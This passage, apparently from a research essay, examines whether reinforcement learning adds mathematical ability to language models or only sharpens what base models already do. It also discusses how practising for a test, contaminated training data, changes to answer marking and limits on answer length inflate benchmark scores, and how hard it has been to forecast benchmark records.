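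Parameter count is also a worse measure of scale than it used to be. Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that developers who expect heavy use of a model now prefer to train a smaller one on more tokens, because it is cheaper to run. Training compute can then grow while size stays the same, as it did between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. So a smaller model outperforming a larger one is not in itself evidence against a compute boundary.

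Hooker's argument is strongest for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues plotted the scores of leading commercial models against compute and found a clear gain from extra compute on GPQA Diamond, but none on MATH Lvl 5 or a set of mock AIME problems. These samples are small, and the best models may have had little room to improve on MATH. Still, a developer can usefully estimate a knowledge-test score from the compute budget, at least if the test allows no written working. For a mathematics test, the developer also has to specify the post-training recipe and the date.

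## Did post-training add mathematical ability or bring out what base models had?

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning raised one base model's score on AIME 2024 by 62 points. Training may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only have made the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

If post-training only makes a base model's rare correct answers common, models post-trained from it can solve only the problems it already solves occasionally, and the MATH boundary should stop rising as recipes approach that limit. The base model's occasional successes don't imply such a limit if post-training adds ability.

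### Counting rare successes

Researchers study this question with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves in 2 per cent of attempts has a pass@1 of 0.02 and a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The standard estimate is

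pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of all such picks that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer among four and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs include the correct one, so the estimate is 0.5. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. Putting the observed share of 1/4 into the simpler formula would give 0.44, and that shortcut is too low on average.

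A model's pass@k on a test is the average of its pass@k on each problem. A model that solves each problem in 30 per cent of its attempts has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@100 of almost 1. A model that always solves the same 30 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest scores 0.30 on both.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six tests, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct, with k up to 128 or 1,024. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a test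 of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

They also followed one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through training on olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. These are its scores, in per cent, on 821 held-out problems from that collection and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
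|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By step 450, the trained model solved about 43 fewer Omni-MATH problems than the base model, with 256 attempts at each. On MATH500 it solved only four fewer, and at step 150 it had solved five more. Yue and colleagues write that base models overtake the trained ones on every test. That is too strong for these figures, but they do support the weaker claim that training greatly improved pass@1 and hardly improved pass@256.

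On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Two later results also suggest that post-training brings out ability the base model already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 arithmetic word problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model from before reinforcement learning solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes work by Karan and Du, who sampled from a base model without further training, using a method that favours the answers to which the model already assigns the highest probability. Their results on MATH500 came close to those of reinforcement learning.

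Yue and colleagues also compared a Qwen base model with a version distilled by training on R1's written solutions, and the distilled model stayed clearly ahead at every k. The limit they found therefore applies to reinforcement learning, not to post-training in general.

### The reply from longer training

In May 2025, a group led by NVIDIA researchers responded with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered only one subject. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and trained it for much longer, on puzzles as well as mathematics. To stop the model settling early on one way of answering, they penalised it for drifting from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy. They claimed, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises it, that the trained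 model could solve some problems that the starting model had failed to solve even when sampled extensively.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the eight authors had worked on ProRL, including ProRL's first author, so the retest did not come from a rival group.

The starting model already had some of the abilities that ProRL appeared to add. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the ProRL model solved 96 per cent of questions in one attempt and the starting model solved 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model still led at the largest number of attempts tried.

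Over all 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that it had solved. Mathematics accounted for only 9 of the gains but 62 of the losses. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average will miss it completely in 37 per cent of runs of that length. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

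ProRL therefore extended what its starting model could do, but mostly on puzzles, so it is weak evidence about mathematics. It is even weaker evidence about base models, because the starting model had already learned long reasoning from R1.

### Do lucky answers favour the base model?

Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of hitting a given answer within 1,024 attempts, and would almost certainly hit it within 8,192. Language models don't guess evenly, but a model that gives many different wrong answers has more chances of being right by accident. Reinforcement learning reduces that variety. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's final answers were much more concentrated than the starting model's. With 8,192 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the starting model got 28 problems right and ProRL got 25, a difference that could easily come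 from luck.

Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems by hand to check whether the base model had reached correct answers by luck. On GSM8K, it had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it answered. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could guess, it had at least one valid solution for 5 of 6 problems. Base models also caught up on programming tasks, where a program must pass a set of tests and is very unlikely to do so by luck.

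Judging the reasoning can be difficult, though. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions to AIME problems as examples of correct reasoning. In one of them, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so the final answer is right. The method is sound, but a strict marker would reject the solution.

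Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the stricter check at scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, comparing Qwen2.5 32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used a language model to judge the reasoning in each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed well ahead on the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

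The advantage was unclear on MATH500 and another competition set, where the base model soon found valid solutions, and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues also relied on an 8-billion-parameter judge model, although they checked some of its judgments by hand.

They also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 10 per cent, and that a fifth of a model's attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, while sound attempts earn 0.9 on average and flawed ones 0.1. The update favours attempts with above-average rewards, so sound reasoning becomes more common even though the program checks only the answers.

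The argument explains how reinforcement learning can improve reasoning, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes the model already reasons soundly some of the time.

Its main assumption can also fail. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes tasks on which a model learned to answer correctly even though its written reasoning had almost no influence on the answer. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model came to answer nearly all of the easy questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

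### When each side is right

Only a public model's developer knows what was in its pre-training data, so an ability that seems new after post-training may already have been in the base model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models with 100 million parameters entirely on artificial arithmetic word problems. Pre-training used only problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then used problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer only if every step was correct, which rules out most lucky guesses.

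On problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points when the model was trained on 11-to-14-operation problems, which the base model could occasionally solve. This training even helped with 15-to-20-operation problems, which the base model almost always failed.

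The base model also needed some exposure to the material in pre-training. When the stories had a new setting, reinforcement learning failed if simple examples of that setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data, and worked if they made up 1 per cent.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, looked more closely at what the base model needs. The task was to apply a sequence of two to four operations to a five-digit string. One operation moved the first digit to the end, and the other added 3 to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. All the models below performed each operation alone with near-perfect accuracy, but they differed in how many examples of mixed sequences they had seen.

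| Model | Mixed examples seen | pass@64 before reinforcement learning | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 300 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Qwen3 knew the parts but never produced a complete solution, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. After 100 examples, it solved some problems, and reinforcement learning then enabled it to solve many more. Gemma, which seems to be an exception, apparently had enough successes to start from. Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning.

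So reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model on problems it already solves fairly often. It can also help the model solve somewhat harder problems if the model knows the parts and occasionally combines them correctly. It does nothing on problems where the model never produces a complete solution. Most of Yue and colleagues' tests are school and competition mathematics, which is common in pre-training data, and this would explain why they saw mostly sharpening. The evidence for this reconciliation comes from tiny models or artificial tasks, and Qu doesn't claim that it applies to large models and real mathematics.

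The order of training also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to models from partway through pre-training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When supervised training came first, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1.

Mid-training, an intermediate stage that continues pre-training on data closer to the target task, can supply the missing successes. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems, with equal compute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models after a teacher helped with problems at the edge of their ability. In that case, the new ability may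 come from the teacher and become reliable through reinforcement learning.

### What this means for the boundary

Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right that reinforcement learning only brings out what base models already had, the capability boundary could still rise for a long time before it came near the base model's limit. Their trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 76 per cent of MATH500 problems in one attempt, while its base model solved 96 per cent at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). On Omni-MATH, which is harder, the figures were 28 and 69 per cent. Training had closed about two thirds of the gap between the base model's single-attempt score and its pass@256 on MATH500, but less than a third on Omni-MATH. Lucky answers inflate pass@256, so the actual limit is lower than these figures suggest.

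The limit also varies with the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so pass@k keeps rising with k, and no value of k shows the most a model can do. In training, the limit depends on how many attempts the developer has the budget to sample. When Yue and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem instead of 8, the trained model's pass@128 improved slightly. Larger reinforcement learning budgets could therefore raise the boundary at the same pre-training compute.

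Distillation can also carry a model past its own base model's limit, and better pre-training data or mid-training can produce a base model with a higher limit. The MATH boundary can therefore keep moving even if reinforcement learning never adds ability. On the sharpening view, when one base model is trained by reinforcement learning alone, gains should shrink as pass@1 approaches the base model's pass@k. If reinforcement learning can extend ability, later rounds should also raise pass@k at large k, because the model becomes able to solve problems that were once too hard.

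The closest evidence on how to spend a fixed compute budget favours the view that post-training brings out ability the base model already had. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies how total compute is split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning kept raising pass@1, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly in all but the smallest model, which had 20 million parameters. In the larger models, extra pre-training could raise pass@16 more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning.

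The leaderboard can't be used to decide between the two views, because it records one score per model, not how often the model would succeed over many attempts. A rising MATH boundary is consistent with both. Even the fragile estimate of 0.94 for recent 13-billion-parameter models on MATH Lvl 5 is below the 0.96 that a 7-billion-parameter base model reached on MATH500 with 256 attempts, although the Level 5 problems are harder. Multiple-choice tests can't distinguish the two views either, because random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99 per cent on a four-option question.

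A better test would be to sample one older base model thousands of times on recent, hard problems and check its reasoning. If its descendants, trained without a stronger teacher, reliably solved problems that it had never solved, sharpening would be a poor explanation. The same sampling is useful to a developer before post-training a base model, since Bansal and colleagues found that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards.

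## How much of the rise comes from the test rather than the model?

A model's MATH Lvl 5 score can rise without the model getting better at mathematics in general. The developer may have trained it on the kinds of problem the test contains, or the test problems may have leaked into its training data. The people who run the test can also raise scores by marking answers differently or letting models write for longer. On a plot of score against pre-training compute, each of these changes looks the same as a better training recipe.

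### Practising for the test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied what they call training on the test task, which means using knowledge of what a test asks to choose training data, without using the test items themselves. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Alibaba, for example, put instruction data into the pre-training of Qwen 1.5, and Meta chose Llama 3's pre-training mixture after extensive trials on benchmarks. Stability AI rewrote some of the pre-training text for its StableLM 2 models to look more like question answering.

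Developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore divided 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. They then fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where r is the guessing score and C is pre-training compute. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches a threshold c, then climbs at the rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 points on GSM8K, the arithmetic word problems.

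Next, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning. The newer models' lead vanished on both tests, mostly because the older models improved so much. Some of the older models had previously scored no better than guessing.

This practice took very little compute. The mathematics examples contain 200 million tokens, and each model was trained on them three times. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that takes about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.03 per cent of the pre-training compute of Llama 2 7B.

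Fine-tuning might erase any difference between models, including real ones. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a difference whose cause they knew, by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data and comparing them with the originals. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models led the older ones, and this lead vanished when both groups were fine-tuned further. They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and GSM8K score. It was right 74 per cent of the time, but only 52.5 per cent when the older models had been fine-tuned on the practice data, where guessing would give 50.

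The data don't rule out some other improvement on mathematics. In a more detailed version of the analysis, the newer models' remaining lead on GSM8K was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, which is consistent with a true lead of up to about 6 points. The MMLU estimate is more precise, and a lead of more than about 1.4 points would be inconsistent with it.

### Unreal, or only narrow?

On MMLU, the newer models' higher scores reflect little additional knowledge. The usual prompt gives the question and four lettered answers, and the model responds with a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt gives only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran MMLU this way, the newer models had no significant lead.

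They also tried the reverse on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, both of which normally use the cloze format. Newer models had no lead on either test in that format, but when the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered answers, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Leaked answers would not explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats. The newer models had become better at answering lettered questions.

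Mathematics has no such simple check. A model that goes from guessing to solving word problems it has not seen before has learned more than a format, but the new ability may be narrow. It would be valuable to a developer whose users bring similar problems, and perhaps of little use to one building an assistant for research mathematicians. Measuring how narrow it is would require a kind of test that nobody has prepared models for.

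Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare practising for the test to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at 2,340 metres. Runners from high places had an advantage there, and athletes from elsewhere later took up altitude training. A capability boundary describes what competitive developers achieve, so gains from practice rightly count towards it. But the source of a rise still affects how long it will continue. Once most competitive developers give their models enough practice, more practice adds little, and any further rise has to come from something else.

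Practice for the test accounted for most of the rise in the boundary among the 56 base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew one line through the best scores at each level of compute for the older models, and another for all the models. When every model was given this practice, the area between the two lines shrank to a sixth of its original size.

### The same check on the leaderboard's tests

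Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison on five of the six tests from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. They left out IFEval because it tests instruction following and they were using base models. They did not prepare new practice data, so the models had practised on general multiple-choice questions or general mathematics. The table gives the newer models' lead as a share of the gap between the best and worst models on each test.

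| Test | Lead at equal compute | After shared practice | Still statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.0% | Vanishes | No |
| MMLU | 15.3% | Vanishes | No |
| GPQA | 14.5% | Vanishes | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 13.7% | Shrinks by 19% | Yes |
| MUSR | 12.1% | Vanishes | No |
| MATH Lvl 5 | 10.0% | Shrinks by 33% | Yes |
| BBH | 9.7% | Shrinks by 40% | No |

The lead that remained on MMLU-Pro may come from a mismatch in format. Its questions have ten options, while the practice questions mostly had four, so the models had little practice choosing the letters E to J. When the researchers removed six wrong options from every question, the lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

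Newer models then keep a clear lead on only one of the five tests, MATH Lvl 5, which is also the one whose boundary moved. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice data was mismatched to this test too, because the MATH problems contain far more LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. Newer base models may instead have been better at hard mathematics. Practice on problems written in LaTeX would help to distinguish the two explanations.

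In the table, newer models led at equal compute on GPQA, MUSR, MMLU-Pro and BBH, while in the rolling test the boundaries for these tests held. The two results can both be right because the studies measure different things. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared average scores of base models from before and after November 2023, while Zhang and colleagues followed the best post-trained models from mid-2024 onwards. Multiple-choice practice takes so little compute that the best descendants of older base models had probably received it by then. A newer base model with this practice built in would raise the average but not the boundary.

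Results for finished models are consistent with this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined 36 instruction-tuned and chat models and found that the newer ones had a smaller lead, which also disappeared once all the models had been given the same practice. They expected the lead to be smaller because instruction data usually include some material that resembles benchmarks.

Their evidence bears less on the later rise in mathematics because the newest of the 56 base models dates from June 2024, the last month of the leaderboard's first period. The study therefore ends where the rolling test's comparisons begin.

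The shape of the later rise also doesn't quite fit the idea that practice for the test was the main cause. Practice helps small models a great deal. On MMLU, 64,000 practice examples lowered the compute at which models began to beat guessing from about 10^22 FLOP to 6 × 10^20, and the result on GSM8K was similar. But the MATH Lvl 5 boundary rose mainly at high compute, and in the first check no later model below 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP beat the old curve. Practice could still be the main cause if Level 5 problems are too hard for small models however much practice they get.

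A direct check would be to fine-tune the leaderboard's main base models on the same mathematics practice data and compare old and new ones at equal compute. Fine-tuning all 56 models on both sets of practice data took about 10,000 H100 hours. Only 26 base models had ten or more descendants in any of the leaderboard's periods.

### Leaked problems

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in training data. According to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, the MATH collection has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, and MATH Lvl 5 consists of the 1,324 hardest test problems. A developer can train on the 7,500 as practice for the test without contaminating the model, unless the training data also includes any of the 1,324. This can easily happen, because both sets have been public since 2021.

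Only a fairly large leak would explain the rise. Suppose a model would solve 54 per cent of the problems unaided, and has also memorised the answers to a random 15 per cent of them. It would have solved about half of the memorised problems anyway, so its score rises by 0.15 × 0.46, or about 0.07. That is roughly the rise the rolling test implied for a typical quarter, and the model would have to memorise about 200 problems to produce it.

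The leak would not have to affect every model to raise the boundary, because the boundary depends on the top few per cent. Using a high quantile prevents one strange model, such as the suspicious descendant of Llama 3.2 1B, from setting the boundary, but it doesn't protect against a popular fine-tuning dataset that contains leaked problems. Such a dataset could raise the scores of dozens of models at once, and those scores would look like independent confirmation of a better method.

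Something like this may have happened on the first leaderboard. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues quote Hugging Face as saying it replaced that leaderboard because some models had possibly trained on benchmark data or very similar data. Hugging Face named GSM8K and TruthfulQA in particular, because some instruction-tuning datasets included them. These are the two tests whose boundaries jumped between the leaderboard's first and second periods. The match is suggestive, but Hugging Face's explanation covers both leaked test items and ordinary practice on similar data.

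### Predicting AIME 2025 from MATH-500

Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in a different set of scores, from leading models tested by the company Artificial Analysis. They used two mathematics tests: MATH-500, which is older than all of the models, and AIME 2025, whose problems came out on 6 February 2025. Models released before that date could not have trained on the AIME problems. If later models had, their AIME scores should be higher than their MATH-500 scores would predict. The regression is

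logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × P

where P is 1 for models released on or after 6 February 2025 and 0 for earlier ones. The logit of a score s is log(s/(1 − s)). If both scores follow S-shaped curves in compute that run from 0 to 1, their logits lie on a straight line, and γ measures how far the later models sit above it.

An independent reanalysis, *A cross-benchmark shift test applied to AIME-2025 scores*, covered 115 models with both AIME-2025 and MATH-500 scores. Of these, 90 fell in the range of MATH-500 scores shared by models from before the date (28) and after it (62). The reanalysis estimated γ at 0.58, with a standard error of 0.33. To test how often chance would produce so large a shift, it shuffled the before and after labels 2,000 times among models with similar MATH-500 scores. The p-value was 0.15, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Zhang and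 colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence of contamination.

A shift of 0.58 logits would raise a score of 50 per cent to 64 per cent. If leaked problems had that effect, they would seriously distort comparisons between models. The data are also compatible with a shift of up to about 1.11 logits, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to 75 per cent.

Whether the shift is statistically significant also depends on how one calculates the p-value. The estimate is 1.77 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary one-sided test. Shuffling within bands of similar MATH-500 scores is more cautious because it allows for differences in skill between the two groups. But with this standard error, even the ordinary test would miss a true shift of 0.58 nearly half the time, so a null result is weak evidence that there was no shift.

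As a check on the method, the reanalysis added an artificial 0.8 to the logits of all the later models, and the test detected the shift (p = 0.0005). However, the 0.8 was added to the 0.58 already there. The check therefore shows that the test can detect a shift of about 1.38, enough to raise a score from 50 to 80 per cent, but not that it can detect a shift of 0.8 alone.

A positive γ could also reflect a real improvement in reasoning. Models trained in long written reasoning became common around the time AIME 2025 came out. If long reasoning helps more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500 problems, later models would score above the line without having seen any of the answers. The regression can't separate this effect from a leak.

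Contamination of MATH-500 would push the estimate the other way. Suppose leaked problems raised the later models' MATH-500 scores from 90 per cent to 95 but left the earlier models' scores unchanged. With the fitted slope of 1.36, the regression would predict AIME logits about 1.0 higher for the later models. That would be enough to hide an AIME leak that raised scores from 50 per cent to 73.

Even a clear result on AIME 2025 would be weak evidence about the boundary for MATH Lvl 5. The same method can't be used on MATH, because it needs models from before and after a test's release, and the MATH problems were public before any leaderboard model was submitted. It would be more useful to write new problems of Level 5 difficulty and test old and new models on both these and the original problems. If the newer models' lead was much smaller on the new problems, leaks would be a likely cause.

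### Re-marking the mathematics answers

In February 2025, Hugging Face changed how the leaderboard marked mathematics. Under the old rules, a model had to end its solution with the words "Final answer is", the answer and a set closing phrase. Many models put the answer in a box instead, and the old program found no answer to mark. It also rejected 0.333333 where the answer key had 1/3, and could not read many answers given as intervals, sets or matrices.

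The new program, Math-Verify, raised algebra scores most, by 8.27 points, compared with 4.66 for the whole test. The effect varied greatly between model families. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. NVIDIA's AceMath models took the top places, with models derived from Qwen just below them.

None of these models had changed, but a researcher who fitted the MATH boundary a week before the re-marking and again a week after would have seen it jump.

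Zhang and colleagues probably used the new scores, though they do not say so. Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models submitted by mid-February, and Zhang and colleagues' table has 4,576 rows and runs into March, so they must have downloaded it after the change. If they did use the new scores, the same program scored the models from every period, and the rescoring did not cause the rise.

The timing supports this even if some old marks remained in the table. A switch from old marks to new ones would have raised scores in January to March 2025, but the share of models above the old MATH curve was highest earlier, in July to September 2024.

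The old marks would probably have hidden part of the rise. Qwen models became much more common on the leaderboard. Descendants of Qwen2.5 14B went from fewer than ten in each of the first two periods to 185 in the last. A program that missed more than half of their correct answers would have kept many of the strongest newer models below the curve.

Re-marking also reduced the effect of practising for the test. Under the old rules, a developer could add many points to a model's score by teaching it to finish with the set phrase. This adds almost nothing under Math-Verify, so the new marks are a better guide to mathematical ability.

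Zhang and colleagues followed the leaderboard's procedure for the models they tested themselves, but they do not say which marking program they used. If it was the old one, the newer models' scores are too low, and the boundary rose by more than the comparison shows.

### When a model runs out of room

Every evaluation limits how much a model may write. If a model reaches the limit before stating its answer, the problem counts as wrong. A limit therefore lowers scores most for models that reason at length.

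Suppose one model can solve 80 per cent of the problems, but half of its correct solutions are longer than the limit allows, so it scores 40 per cent. Another model can solve only 60 per cent, but its solutions all fit within the limit, so it scores 60 per cent. With a high enough limit, the first model would score higher than the second.

Zhang and colleagues do not report the answer-length limit used for MATH Lvl 5, so the size of its effect on their boundary is unknown. A tight limit makes the newest reasoning models look worse than they are, whereas practice and leaks can make newer models look better. If the limit was tight, the boundary rose less than it would have if models had had room to finish their answers. The limit can matter, since the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero jumped during training when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

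### What newer models do with more tokens

A higher limit lets a model use more inference compute, the computation it does while answering. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much this raises scores. Their main experiment used six commercial models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI. One of the five tests was FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems.

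Each model made ten separate attempts at every problem. In each attempt, it could run Python programs, submit up to 999 answers, and summarise its earlier work when it ran short of space. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was correct. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

FrontierMath evaluations commonly allow 1 million tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues raised this to 10 million, which increased scores by 11.7 points on average, with a reported uncertainty of 11.0 points either way. The estimate is imprecise partly because they used only 12 problems, so each one is worth more than 8 points.

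The benefit of a larger token budget depended heavily on the test. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, rose by 11.9 points when the budget grew from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On HealthBench, a medical test, a much larger budget added only 0.3 points. So a published score is close to what the model can do on some tests, but depends strongly on the budget on others.

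Larger budgets explain only part of the progress, because newer models also did better than older ones at the same budget. McFadyen and colleagues divided this improvement into three parts: how many problems a model could solve in at least two attempts, how often it solved them, and how many tokens a solution took. On FrontierMath, newer models solved more problems, especially hard ones, and solved them more consistently, but they did not use significantly fewer tokens. Newer models did use significantly fewer tokens on four of the six tests in this part of the analysis.

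The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving on FrontierMath at relatively small budgets, while most of the later ones kept gaining as the budget grew. A comparison at a small fixed budget would therefore miss part of the newer models' advantage. But if each new generation gets a larger budget than the last, crediting the whole rise to the model overstates its progress.

The scoring rule is generous because a user who receives several different answers may not know which one is right. On FrontierMath, repeated answers added 6.4 points over the first answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most tests.

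These results can't be used to correct the MATH Lvl 5 boundary. The leaderboard gave models no tools and only one answer per problem, and its problems are much easier than FrontierMath's. The study also compares models by release date, not by pre-training compute, so the newer models may also have had more pre-training compute. To separate the effects of release date and pre-training compute, an evaluator would have to test old and new models with similar pre-training compute over the same range of token budgets.

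## Can the movement of a boundary be forecast?

In August 2021, the best language model solved 6.9 per cent of the problems in MATH, the collection that later supplied the questions for MATH Lvl 5. That month the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had released MATH, opened a contest to predict the record score on 30 June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters entered through Hypermind, which pays for accurate probabilities, and their central forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 per cent. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the record was 50.3 per cent, a level the forecasters had not expected until 2025.

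A Google model set that record on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published a day later, the forecast for 2022 would have looked far more accurate, but it would have been out of date the next day.

The forecasters' largest error was on mathematics, but the contest also covered three other tests. They expected 57.1 per cent on the knowledge test MMLU, and the record was about 68 per cent, a score they had also considered very unlikely. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video test and somewhat slower on a test of image recognition under deliberate interference.

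### Were the forecasters careless?

Steinhardt considered this explanation. The prizes were small, at about $20 per question for the average entrant, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be on some questions.

However, forecasts made under better conditions were not much more accurate. The experienced forecaster Eli Lifland published his own forecast for MATH, and the result was even further outside his range. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH record for 2026, using software without those limits. Google's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt had thought the contest's forecast for 2025 surprisingly high. He concluded that progress really had been surprising, and that most machine-learning researchers would probably have done worse than the forecasters.

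He does not say what raised the score. A reader's comment on his post offers a partial explanation. When the forecasters made their predictions, the only published results came from fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3 given a few worked examples, and neither used written reasoning. Low scores from two early methods were weak evidence of what a better method could reach, and the commenter argues that the forecasters should have given even a score of 80 per cent more than a 5 per cent chance.

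The low starting score also made the forecast harder, because an S-shaped curve is almost flat near its floor. In percentage points, the rise was more than seven times what the forecasters expected (43.4 instead of 5.8). In logits, which stretch out the ends of the scale, it was about four times the forecast (2.6 instead of 0.67). The flat start of the curve explains some of the error, but much of it remains. Larger training runs may have contributed to the rise along with better recipes, since the contest was about the record score with no limit on compute.

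In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. He had seen one year of rapid progress by then, and the MATH record was in the middle of the scale. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. But two results near the middle don't show that the forecasts had the right range, because the results would also have fallen near the middle if the range had been much too wide.

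### Reinforcement-learning compute as a second axis

The horizontal axis of the capability boundary does not include post-training compute. If scores also rose predictably with post-training compute, a forecaster could estimate how far the boundary would move as developers used more of it.

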